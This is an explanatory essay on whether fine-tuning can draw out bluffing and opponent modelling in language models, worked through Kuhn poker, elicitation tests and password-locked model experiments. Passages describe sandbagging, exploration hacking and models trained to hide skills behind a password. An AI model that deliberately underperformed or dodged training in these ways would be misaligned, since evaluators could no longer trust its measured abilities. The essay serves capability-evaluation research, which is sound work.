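# Can Training Draw Out Bluffing and Opponent Prediction in Language Models?

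## Bluffing, predicting opponents, and drawing out a skill

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Researchers often test how well such a model reasons about other players by having it play games. In chess, both players see the whole board. In poker, and in party games such as Werewolf, where some players belong to a secret team, every player knows something the others do not. Playing these games well requires bluffing and opponent prediction, which are much less useful in chess. Bluffing is an action or statement meant to mislead an opponent about one's position. Opponent prediction is estimating what another player knows, intends or will do from what that player has done and said.

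Language models often do badly at games that require bluffing and predicting opponents, but a bad result alone doesn't show why. The model may have had too little training of the right kind, or it may be unable to learn the skill no matter how much training it gets. Anyone who uses tests to judge what a model could do needs to know which, because a weakness that a little extra training removes offers no protection against someone who does that training.

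### Training, and what the usual tests leave out

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which gives it a broad base of information. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that information. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, it makes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and the training makes the better attempts more likely. Developers use automatic scoring especially where a program can check correctness, as in mathematics and code. The model plays a game through a harness, the software and prompts that let it see the game, remember it and act in it.

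Nothing in these stages rules out bluffing. Text from the web presumably includes poker manuals and accounts of hidden-role games, though reading about bluffs does not expose the reader to losses from bad ones. Models have mostly had intensive practice at other tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that reasoning systems (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) have improved markedly in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions, where someone can verify each step.

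Common benchmarks consist of fixed questions with one right answer each, and no opponent gains when the model gets one wrong. A geometry problem, for example, does not get harder when the solver becomes predictable. Developers therefore learn almost nothing from a top score about whether the model can bluff or predict an opponent.

Games also provide an automatic score, based on who wins the chips, but it is a much rougher guide to a single decision than an answer key is. A very small version of poker shows why.

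### Kuhn poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Harold Kuhn reduced poker to three cards so that he could compute every optimal strategy by hand. The cards, from lowest to highest, are a jack (J), a queen (Q) and a king (K). Two players each put in one chip, the ante, and draw one card; nobody sees the third. The first player either checks, staking nothing more, or bets one chip. If the first player checks, the second can also check, in which case the higher card wins, or bet one chip, in which case the first player must match the bet (call) or concede the hand (fold). If the first player bets, the second must call or fold. The loser therefore loses one chip if nobody bets or somebody folds, and two chips if a bet is called.

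A player should never call with a jack or fold a king. The second player also gains nothing by betting a queen after a check, because a jack will fold and a king will call. The harder choices are how often to bet a jack, how often to call with a queen, and whether the first player should open with a bet.

Kuhn found a family of solutions for the first player. In the simplest, the first player checks every card, then calls a bet with every king and a third of queens. The second player has only one solution. After a check, they bet every king and a third of jacks, and they call an opening bet with every king and a third of queens. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which Kuhn attributed to having to act first.

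The bluff in this game is the second player's bet with a jack. Checking the jack loses one chip for certain, since either of the other cards beats it. Suppose the second player bets instead. Half the time the opponent holds the king, calls, and takes two chips. The other half of the time the opponent holds the queen. Let c be the rate at which a queen calls; the bet then loses two chips with probability c and wins one chip with probability 1 − c. The average result is

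1/2 × (−2) + 1/2 × [c × (−2) + (1 − c) × 1] = −1/2 − 3c/2.

Checking gives −1, so bluffing gains 1/2 − 3c/2 chips over checking and is the better choice only if c is below 1/3. The bluff is worth half a chip more than a check against an opponent who folds every queen, and a whole chip less against one who calls with every queen. Since the jack and the betting are the same in both cases, a player with no estimate of c can't tell whether the bluff is good. To that extent, bluffing well against a particular person depends on predicting what they will do.

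The same calculation can be made from the other player's side. The second player bets every king and a third of the jacks, so a quarter of the bets are bluffs. A first player who calls with a queen wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips otherwise, for an average of −1, the same as folding. If the second player bluffed with more than a third of the jacks, the first player should always call with a queen, and if the second player bluffed with fewer, the first player should always fold it. At Kuhn's rates, neither player can gain by exploiting the other's habits.

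A plan of this kind, which chooses among actions at set probabilities, is a mixed strategy. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) notes that Kuhn poker has no equilibrium without mixing, and that its equilibria contain some deceptive play. A benchmark therefore can't store one correct answer to "should one bet this jack?", because only the frequency of betting over many hands can be right or wrong. Judging each bet by its result would also be unreliable. When queens call a third of the time, a sound bluff loses two chips two times out of three, so a grader using results would usually mark it as a mistake.

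We can still measure exactly how wrong a frequency is. The table below varies only how often the second player bets a jack after a check. The second player otherwise plays as Kuhn prescribes, and the first player knows the rate and makes the best possible reply.

| Jacks that the second player bets | Bluffs as a share of all such bets | Best reply by the first player | First player's average per hand |
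|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Fold every queen to a bet; open by betting every king | +1/18 |
| One in three | 1/4 | Nothing does better than always checking | −1/18 |
| One in two | 1/3 | Check every king; call with every queen | 0 |
| All | 1/2 | Check every king; call with every queen | +1/6 |

Exploitability is how much a perfectly informed opponent could win on average against a given strategy. If the players take turns going first, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Bluffing too little and bluffing too much are both errors, and exploitability measures them on the same scale. A player who never bluffs but otherwise plays correctly has an exploitability of 1/18 of a chip per hand, and one who bluffs with every jack after a check has twice that.

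Winnings against a strong opponent are a poor substitute for this measure. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) calculates the results for a "nit", a cautious player who bets and calls only with a king. The nit breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, just as a perfect player would, because the equilibrium opponent calls at the rate that makes bluffing and checking equally good. Never bluffing therefore loses no chips on average. But an opponent who knows the nit's strategy and plays the best reply wins 0.25 chips a hand. A researcher who tested a model only against equilibrium play could fail to notice that it never bluffs.

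The nit also shows how much an equilibrium player fails to win. A program can follow Kuhn's rates from a list, without predicting its opponent, and still not lose on average. To win the other quarter of a chip, it has to predict its opponent. Murgoci and colleagues trained a neural network to do this and let it play long runs of hands against the same opponent. The network was a dedicated poker player, a kind of system that language models still struggle to match. In Kuhn poker, it won about 0.38 big blinds (the standard unit of wager) per hand against the weak players it had trained with. When they hid the record of earlier hands from the same network, it won 0.09. Against weak players that were new to it, the figures were 0.10 with the record and 0.03 without, so the record still helped, though the winnings were smaller.

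Kuhn also showed that how often the second player should bluff depends on the ante, a, and the bet, b. With a jack, the rate is b/(2a + b), which is one time in three when the bet equals the ante and one time in five when the bet is half the ante. Once the bet reaches twice the ante, the second player need not bluff at all. A model that has picked up "one in three" from a textbook therefore knows the right rate when the bet equals the ante, but may not have the general skill.

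### Capability and propensity

A player may be able to do the whole calculation above and still check every jack. Such a player has the capability to bluff but lacks the propensity, which is the tendency to use that capability. An ordinary test score mixes the two. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay on testing models for dangerous abilities, concedes that the line between capability and propensity is hard to draw precisely. For practical purposes, it defines a capability as an upper limit on a model's score in a particular setting.

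Capability elicitation means getting a model to show the best performance it can reach, by prompting, tools or a little training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's ordinary score and its score after elicitation. Redwood Research describes two common methods. Testers can prompt a version of the model that its developers have trained to help with any request, perhaps with extra software around it. Or they can fine-tune the model on some examples of the task and measure it on others. The training set can be small. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people judging answers with a language model's help, fine-tuned GPT-4o on just 72 records of how its two best participants did their research.

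Neither method guarantees finding the best a model can do. Redwood Research points out that imitating people may even hold a model back, because the strategies that suit a model best can differ from the ones a person would demonstrate. A model that improves only a little after copying good human poker players may have done so because their strategies don't suit its particular strengths.

### Drawing out a skill and teaching one

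When fine-tuning raises a model's score, it may have made the model use an ability it already had, or it may have taught the model something new. Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning can each have either effect, depending on where the examples or attempts come from. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue against the common habit of treating supervised fine-tuning as mere imitation and reinforcement fine-tuning as discovery.

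Their argument rests on a formula for reinforcement fine-tuning of the usual kind, which rewards good attempts and penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of an action is proportional to

old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Apply this to the jack. Suppose that a model bets it 1% of the time, that its training opponent folds every queen, and that β is 0.1 chips. The bluff is then worth half a chip more than the check, training multiplies the odds of bluffing by e⁵, or about 148, and the model ends up bluffing 60% of the time. On a scoreboard that would look like a new ability. Yet the model could make the bet from the start, and training only changed how often it did so. It has not learned Kuhn's frequency either, since 60% is far too high against anyone who notices. Had the opponent called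 with a third of its queens, the bluff would have earned no more than the check and the model would have stayed at 1%.

If the old probability is zero, no reward can raise it. But a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny chance, so exact zeros are rare. Li and Liu therefore ask which behaviours a model can produce in practice, given limits on sampling and training, and they call this set its accessible support. Some behaviours are common. Others are rare but appear with enough sampling, and training that makes these more common still counts as drawing out. A third group depends on a series of unlikely intermediate steps, and a model may reach these behaviours only if training adds search, tools or rewards along the way. Others are out of reach until the model receives new information or a different training process.

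Any model can make a single bet with a jack, which takes one short output. It is much less clear that a model able to count how often an opponent folds, estimate c from the count and adjust its own rate can do all three in order over fifty hands. The two halves of "being able to bluff" may therefore fall on different sides of Li and Liu's distinction. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments of its own, and they do not claim that accessible support has a single agreed measure. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes more formal definitions for the same distinction, between teaching and elicitation, with proofs and simplified models.

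Supervised fine-tuning can also either draw out a skill or teach a new one. *AutoMaster* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers add written advice to a model's instructions, record how it then acts, fine-tune on a selection of those records, and test the model without the advice. When a model is fine-tuned on its own records, this is largely drawing out, because the model could already act that way when told to. But the advice may include specialist knowledge, and to the extent that the model lacked that knowledge, the procedure also teaches. Fine-tuning on thousands of hands from a program that has computed the equilibrium would use the same training method, but could well teach the model betting frequencies it would never have arrived at by itself.

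### Why a model might play badly

A poor score at these games has five possible explanations. Under *unused skill*, the model has the skill but the test fails to draw it out. Under a *training-data gap*, the model lacks the skill because it has had too little relevant practice, but it could learn it. Under a *fixed limit*, no feasible amount of relevant training would give this kind of model the skill. Under *reluctance*, the model could bluff but tends not to, for instance because its developers trained it to be honest. Finally, the *harness or the test* may be at fault, such as when the software drops the record of earlier hands or the match is so short that luck decides it.

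Each of these needs different evidence, and they can occur together. A fixed limit is the hardest to establish, because a failed attempt at training shows only that this attempt failed. Li and Liu similarly caution that a behaviour outside a model's reach is so only for that model, budget and training method, and that stronger pretraining or new data may bring it within reach.

Reluctance probably affects some games more than others. Redwood Research lists an aversion to harmful tasks among the reasons a model might score below its ability, even after training meant to make it help with everything. Honesty training could plausibly have a similar effect on deception. A player can bluff in Kuhn poker by betting with a jack, without saying anything false, while a player on the secret team in Werewolf has to lie to the others in words. If honesty training does lower a model's performance, it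 should do so more in Werewolf than in Kuhn poker.

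## What each explanation predicts, and how to test it

To find out why a model checks every jack, a tester can change one thing at a time: the prompt, the amount of training, the reward, the model's size or the game. The table shows the result to expect under each of the five explanations.

| Test | Unused skill | Training-data gap | Fixed limit | Reluctance | Harness or test at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
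| Better prompt alone | Large gain | Little gain | Little gain | Gain if the prompt makes clear that deception is allowed | Little gain until someone repairs the fault |
| A small amount of training | Most of the gain comes at once | Slow gain that grows with practice | Little gain at any amount | Most of the gain comes at once | Gain only in handling the format |
| Training with a meaningless reward | May gain nearly as much as with the real reward | Gains much less than with the real reward | No gain with either | Some gain possible | Gains if format was the trouble |
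| Separate scores for inference, planning and action | Good when asked directly, poor in play | The weak step improves with practice | One step stays poor | Inference and planning good, deceptive acts rare | Scores recover after the repair |
| Larger models, same training | Quick gains at every size that has the skill | Gains at every size | All sizes level off at a low score | No clear relation to size | The same fault at every size |
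| New deals, opponents, games and settings | Gains spread widely | Gains shrink with distance from the practice | No gain even on new deals | Gains wherever deception pays | Gains only where the repair applies |

Unused skill and reluctance look alike in most rows. The wording of the prompt does the most to separate them.

### Prompts and small amounts of training

A prompt can teach a model strategy as well as give it permission to bluff. If a model starts to bluff once the prompt says that bluffing is legal and expected, it was probably reluctant before, because that statement contains no strategy. Advice to count how often the opponent folds gives the model a method but no betting rate. If that advice is enough to produce good play, the model already had most of the skill. "Bet one jack in three" gives the model the answer, so good play after it proves very little. The tester can also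 rename the cards and bets so that the game looks like an exercise in choosing numbers. A reluctant model should then improve without being taught anything.

Redwood Research gives a reason to expect that training can overcome broad reluctance fairly easily. An aversion that affects many tasks will also show up while developers train a model to help with everything, and that training is likely to remove it. Sandbagging, or deliberately scoring low on a test, could survive that training if the model does it only on a few important tasks.

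The next test is how much training an improvement needs. Redwood Research argues that a habit of holding back should disappear after a few examples, because "do not hold back" is a simple rule to learn. A new procedure should take longer. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes how new procedures formed in a small network. The network was first trained from scratch on invented rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "dff" with "b". Reinforcement fine-tuning then trained it to reduce long strings to a target letter, with a reward that depended only on the final result. A cap on answer length left no room to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. Shortcuts that merged several rules into one step began to spread at around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500, so a test that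 stopped at iteration 4,000 would have missed almost all of this change.

The number of examples is still weak evidence by itself. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems at the edge of their ability. In each of three rounds, the models received 20 worked solutions from a stronger teacher, followed by ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning. The share of test problems that the models solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points. With reinforcement fine-tuning but no teacher, it fell by 0.5 points. Sixty examples is few, but a long worked solution can contain a good deal of new method, so the amount of information in the examples matters more than their number.

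For the same reason, Kuhn poker is a poor game for this test. It has six possible deals, and the second player's equilibrium strategy consists of two rates. A few dozen examples could teach those rates to a model that had no relevant skill before training. Full-sized poker has far too many positions to learn that way, so a sudden gain there is better evidence of a skill the model already had.

Testers can also restrict training to part of the model. Redwood Research notes that fine-tuning can act on any part of a model, including a "soft prompt", a short run of adjustable numbers placed before the input. If training only a soft prompt produces good bluffing over a wide range of positions, most of the skill must lie in the parts that training didn't change.

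### Control runs and separate scores

Besides strategy, training affects the length and layout of a model's answers and how often it makes a legal move. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) separates some of these effects in mathematics. Continuing training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau raised accuracy under lenient marking from 30.0% to 40.8%, and the share of answers with the required tags reached 98.3%. The paper describes the gain in reasoning as modest and the effect of formatting as much larger. In poker, if a harness counts unreadable moves as folds, a model that only learned to write its moves correctly would win more chips without playing any better.

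A control run deals with this by changing only the reward. One version assigns the reward by coin toss, whatever happened in the hand. Another rewards any legal move in the right format. Only the gain beyond these controls can come from the results of the hands. The controls are needed because work by Shao and others, cited in *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that reinforcement fine-tuning can help even when the reward is noisy or spurious.

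Scoring inference, planning and action separately shows where a model's play goes wrong. To measure inference, the tester can ask the model after fifty hands how often this opponent calls with a queen. To measure planning, the tester states the rate, say 20%, and asks whether to bet the jack. (The answer is yes, because the bluff is then worth 0.2 chips more than a check.) The action score comes from what the model does in real hands. If the model answers both questions correctly and still checks, it is failing to act on its plan, and more lessons in poker theory are unlikely to help. Lin and others (2026) found such a "knowing-doing gap" in language models playing small poker games, according to Sattiraju's summary in *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*.

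Sattiraju's own project, at Stanford, scored seven models on 11,000 poker positions, grouped by the action that a poker-solving program recommends. The weakest model overall, Qwen2.5-7B, chose the recommended action 27% of the time. Yet it scored highest on positions where calling was right, because it called almost indiscriminately. A test of bluff-catching alone might therefore have ranked it first. The evidence for distinct poker skills is less firm than this example suggests. When Sattiraju fitted a statistical model without specifying the skills in advance, the result was a single general ability. Separate skills improved the fit only after Sattiraju supplied the categories.

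### Larger models and the ladder of transfer

If a weakness comes from a lack of practice, the same practice should help models of every size. *Composition-RL* (2026) compared models of different sizes on math problems. It joined the problems so that solving one required the answer to another, trained the models on pairs, and tested them on chains of three.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after training on pairs |
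|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The smallest model with the special practice nearly matched the 14-billion-parameter model without it and beat the 30-billion-parameter one, so size did not make up for the missing practice. Similar results for bluffing would be strong evidence of a gap in the training data. If only the larger models improved, the limit would apply only to small models. If none improved, a fixed limit would become more plausible.

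The last row of the table tests transfer, meaning improvement in situations that the training did not include. The tests move from new deals of the same game against the same opponents to new opponents, then new games, then settings that are not games, such as a negotiation. Kuhn poker leaves almost no room for the first test, since a model in training soon meets all six deals. Performance can already fall at the second, with new opponents. The poker network that Murgoci and colleagues trained won about a quarter as much from unfamiliar weak players as from those it had practised against. Before trying an entirely new game, it is useful to change the size of the bet, which also changes the right bluffing rate.

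Results from mathematics suggest that trained skills transfer to new problems only to a limited extent. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The gains from reinforcement fine-tuning carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to solution structures not included in training, though performance on some structures remained fragile. *OMEGA* (2025) found weaker transfer. Models often scored above 69% on single skills they had practised, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. Their scores mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. Bluffing against a particular opponent combines estimating with betting, so models may fail at it in the same way.

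### Why a success counts for more than a failure

If training brings a model that never bluffed close to zero exploitability, that rules out a fixed limit for that model in that game, however many earlier attempts failed. Other models may still have such a limit.

A failed run can have many causes, and one of them is built into a common form of reinforcement fine-tuning. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training compares them with one another. As Cai and colleagues set out, each attempt gets an "advantage",

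advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the spread of rewards in the group,

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the reward teaches the model nothing. The problems it most needs to learn from are then the ones that have no effect.

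Suppose a model holding a jack bets only 1% of the time after its opponent checks. Checking always loses one chip, so if the model checks in every attempt in a group, the results are identical and it has nothing to learn from. With eight attempts per group, this happens 92% of the time (0.99⁸). A short training run could easily end with the model still checking nearly every jack, which would look exactly like a fixed limit.

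Earlier training can also decide the outcome. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught some models to solve problems only by working forwards and others only by working backwards. Reinforcement fine-tuning helped both groups solve somewhat longer problems, but accuracy then levelled off at about 60% for the forward models and 50% for the backward ones. Models that had seen both methods did better because training could select whichever suited the problem. Similarly, Abdulsalam and colleagues found that their network learned shortcuts only if its pretraining had shown several reductions in a row. A network that had seen as many reductions, but in shorter chains, failed to match it under the same reinforcement fine-tuning. Anyone who saw only the failed run might have wrongly blamed the network's design rather than the order of its earlier examples.

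A failure therefore supports a fixed limit only if the same method has taught the model a comparable skill, which shows that the method works, and more data or computing power no longer helps. The comparable skill should share the features that make bluffing hard to learn, such as rare useful actions and results that depend on luck, so arithmetic would not qualify. Redwood Research raises another possible cause of failure, "exploration hacking", in which a model strategically avoids trying a promising approach so that training never rewards it. A simple check is to instruct the model to try the approach.

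### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A successful run leaves open whether the model could already do the task. Researchers have argued about this mostly over mathematics and code, using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, they collect n attempts at a problem, of which c are correct, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

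where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. Suppose that 2 of 100 attempts are correct and k is 50. The fraction is then (50 × 49)/(100 × 99), or about 25%, so pass@50 is about 75%. Pass@1 for the same model is 2%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement fine-tuning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, for k up to 1,024. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the original models solved more when k was large. In one run on competition mathematics, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on new problems from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. Yue and colleagues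 concluded that training had made correct answers more frequent without adding new ways to reason, and had left the models unable to solve some problems they could solve before. But models trained to imitate a stronger model solved more problems than the originals at every k.

One objection to Yue and colleagues' result is that a model can guess the right answer if it gets enough attempts. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, point to probability problems with only 30 possible answers, on which an untrained model reached a perfect score after 8,192 attempts. They prefer to count the problems a model gets right in at least a set share of its attempts. The original model got 1.1% of unfamiliar mathematics problems right in at least 80% of its attempts, compared with 12.0% for a model after reinforcement fine-tuning. Guessing probably doesn't explain all of Yue and colleagues'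 result, however. They found the same pattern in code, where guessing rarely passes the tests. They also read the original model's answers to 25 very hard problems it had solved, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them.

Another reply is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (2025), as Abdulsalam and colleagues describe it, argues that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the original model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *ProRL*, tested its released models on many tasks, with thousands of attempts per question. The later version solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the earlier version raised one-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both it and the original model reached 100% within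 2,048 attempts. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by proposing that training first narrows what a model can solve and later widens it. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite order on two benchmarks, where coverage grew partway through training but ended below its starting point.

Work from 2026 gives better evidence that training can add abilities. Abdulsalam and colleagues' network solved none of the two hardest groups of rewriting problems in 1,024 attempts before reinforcement fine-tuning, but solved such problems within 16 attempts afterwards. They then repeated the experiment with an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. The model learned shortcuts that it had almost never produced before, and on seven of nine circuits it correctly used one that training had never required. Other results still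 point the other way. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the original model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

These findings can all be true. When the original model sometimes succeeds at a task, ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning mostly makes it succeed more often. Models learned new procedures when their existing ones could not earn the reward and they had the component skills to build others, or when a teacher supplied examples. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters in Yue and colleagues' tests, and none of the experiments involved playing against an opponent. Yue and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might give a model experience that it cannot get from single-answer training.

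### Measuring a skill that consists of frequencies

In mathematics, it is a criticism to say that training only made the right answer more frequent, but in poker the frequency is a large part of the skill, so pass@k can't show whether a model bluffs well. If a bet with a jack counts as a success, a model that bets 1% of its jacks has a pass@256 of 92%, while models that bet a third of them or all of them score about 100%. Yet in Kuhn poker the 1% model has an exploitability of 0.054 chips a hand, hardly better than the 0.056 of a player who never bluffs. The measure used by Dragoi and colleagues has the same problem, because it also rises as the model bets more often.

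A tester should instead deal the same position many times and estimate the betting rate. If the true rate is one in three, 100 hands give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish it from one in four. With 900 hands, the margin is about three points. The tester should then vary the bet size, and after that the opponent's habits, to see whether the rate moves in the right direction and by the right amount. In a small game, the tester can also calculate exploitability. In larger games, where calculating it exactly may not be practical, the tester can use winnings against several opponents with known weaknesses as a rougher substitute.

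Pass@k is still useful if each attempt is a whole match and success means meeting a standard set in advance, such as adjusting to the opponent's folding rate within fifty hands. This would help show whether the original model could ever carry out the whole procedure. The standard has to be based on the model's decisions rather than whether it wins, since even a poor player will win a match by luck if it plays enough of them.

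The sampling settings can spoil any of these measures. "Temperature" controls how strongly the harness favours the model's most likely words. At a temperature of zero, which Sattiraju used, the harness always picks the likeliest word. A model that gives "check" a probability of two thirds and "bet" one third would then never bluff. At 0.6, the temperature in Yue and colleagues' main tests, the same model would bet about 24% of the time. Such a model has the right rate, and the harness throws it away. (If the model reasons before each move, the reasoning also varies, and the effect is harder to calculate.)

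### Three candidate fixed limits

A fixed limit could plausibly explain three weaknesses: failing to choose actions with set probabilities, losing track of what other players might hold, and forgetting earlier play in a long game. The experiments in mathematics and code provide only indirect evidence about these weaknesses, and none meets the two conditions for blaming a fixed limit.

Outcome-only rewards don't pull a model's rate of betting the jack towards a third, even though its output is already a list of next-word probabilities that the harness samples from. Unless the opponent calls with exactly a third of queens, either always betting the jack or never betting it earns the most, so training against an opponent who never changes tends towards one of those extremes. Wu and colleagues found that some models' final answers became more concentrated after reinforcement fine-tuning, which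 helps in arithmetic but is harmful here. This is a fault of the reward and doesn't show that the model is incapable of mixing its actions. Training on examples with the right proportions might correct it, as might training against opponents who adapt. A tester can ask the model to take an action 20%, 33% and 50% of the time with no game attached, then repeat the test with a random-number tool. If the tool fixes the play, the model could already choose the rate and failed only to carry it out.

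The second candidate is keeping a probability for every possible hidden situation and revising all of them after each move. In Kuhn poker, the opponent can hold only two cards. A villager in a seven-player game of Werewolf with two werewolves starts with 15 possible pairs of suspects, and in two-player Texas hold'em the opponent can have any of 1,225 starting hands. Models in *OMEGA* failed on problems that combined two skills, which gives some reason to doubt that models will learn such long chains of revision, though the shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues' models learned are somewhat encouraging. A direct test is to ask the model for its probabilities after every move and compare them with the exact answer from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the errors grow with the number of possibilities and further training stops reducing them,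 a limit becomes more likely.

Forgetting is the hardest of the three explanations to distinguish from a problem with the harness, which may have dropped the early hands. Redwood Research describes a more fundamental version of forgetting in models that carry a running memory forward. Such a model might learn over long periods only as a by-product of training on shorter ones, and developers might be unable to train the long-range ability directly because the usual methods work poorly on very long sequences. To test for forgetting, one can give the model the same decision after 5, 50 and 500 hands against an opponent whose habits stay the same, once with the full record and once with a short tally of the opponent's actions. If the model plays well with the tally but poorly with the full record, the fault is in its memory, and a few lines of software could compensate for it.

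## Models with a skill hidden on purpose

A tester can't check the result of applying the table of tests to a model that never bluffs, because nobody knows beforehand whether the model can bluff. Some researchers have therefore tested elicitation methods on models in which they had hidden a skill themselves. If a method fails to bring the skill back, they know the method is at fault and not a missing skill.

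### Building a password-locked model

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. For coding, they fine-tuned a strong model, Deepseek-7B-Coder, on GPT-4's programs to make it stronger. They also fine-tuned a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, on the strong model's answers so that it would at least attempt each problem. They then collected both models' answers to new problems and fine-tuned a new copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder to imitate the strong model's answer when the prompt contained the password and the weak model's answer otherwise.

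The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password instead, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", presumably so that no other odd sentence would unlock the skill. The finished model codes like a poor programmer without the password.

The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. They trained the locked model on problems they had not used for locking, tested it on a third set, and compared its score with the score it got when given the password. They say that a model has a skill if a reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the skill, brings it out. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask for a professional translation from French but couldn't include a French dictionary. A password-locked model has the skill by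 this standard, because the password contains no programming advice.

### Recovery from demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues ran the experiment on four main tasks.

| Task | Problems | Recovery from good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Most of the hidden skill after one or a few |
| Mathematics with written reasoning | 12,500 | Most of the hidden skill after one or a few |
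| Explaining the error in a faulty program | 3,726 | Fast, but well short of the score with the password |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 15,439 | Most of the hidden skill after a few hundred |

On the tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations helped only slightly more than four did. The multiple-choice questions may have needed more demonstrations because each one is only a letter, which contains little information and is easy to memorise. When the model had to explain errors, it seems to have struggled because it could not imitate the demonstrations well. With demonstrations by the strong model itself, whose style it could copy, it scored almost as well as it did with the password.

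Training on one subject also restored performance on others. In one version of the experiment, each subject had its own password, and the model gave weak answers if it saw the password for a different subject. Training on 512 demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance on the others about as well as training on 512 from all subjects, although on the exam questions the amount of recovery varied by subject. Demonstrations also carried over between coding and mathematics. The training can't have taught the model all those subjects, so it must mainly have taught it to stop giving weak answers. However, the models with several passwords were less firmly locked to begin with.

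Poor demonstrations gave much weaker results. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which did worse on the tasks than the locked models did with the password. After training, the models did better than Llama 7B but often scored far below their level with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't close the gap. A model trained on the play of mediocre poker players could likewise play well below its real ability, and a tester could mistake that level for its limit.

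### Recovery from rewards alone

Greenblatt and colleagues used expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement fine-tuning, for cases where nobody can demonstrate good answers but a program can identify them. In each round, the locked model attempts 640 problems, the program picks the 64 best attempts, and the model trains on those. After 50 rounds, this had recovered most of the hidden skill in coding and in explaining errors.

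Reward training did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a very weak model at math. The locked model produced too few correct solutions for training to build on. A model that checks nearly every jack has the same problem, because it produces too few bluffs. Training first on a few demonstrations of middling quality often helped the reward training.

Fine-tuning a finished model may change it only superficially, so a lock added this way could be unusually easy to remove. To test this, the researchers trained small networks to apply simple functions to four digits. Some learned the functions first and were locked later, while others were trained with the lock from the start. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to recover to the same level, but still only a small number.

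### A lock that is harder to open

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and others added circuit-breaking to the password, which trains a model to divert its internal activity from its useful course whenever the password is missing. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs but not its parameters. According to the summary by Le, Tan and Williams-King in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions but steering could not, and only fine-tuning worked on coding tasks.

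The length of the answers may explain part of the difference. Circuit-breaking acts at every word, so it has many chances to damage a long program, while a multiple-choice answer needs only one letter. In the games discussed here, a poker bet is short like a multiple-choice answer, and a speech in Werewolf is long like a program. A prompt that gets a model to bluff with its chips might therefore not be enough to get it to lie well in conversation.

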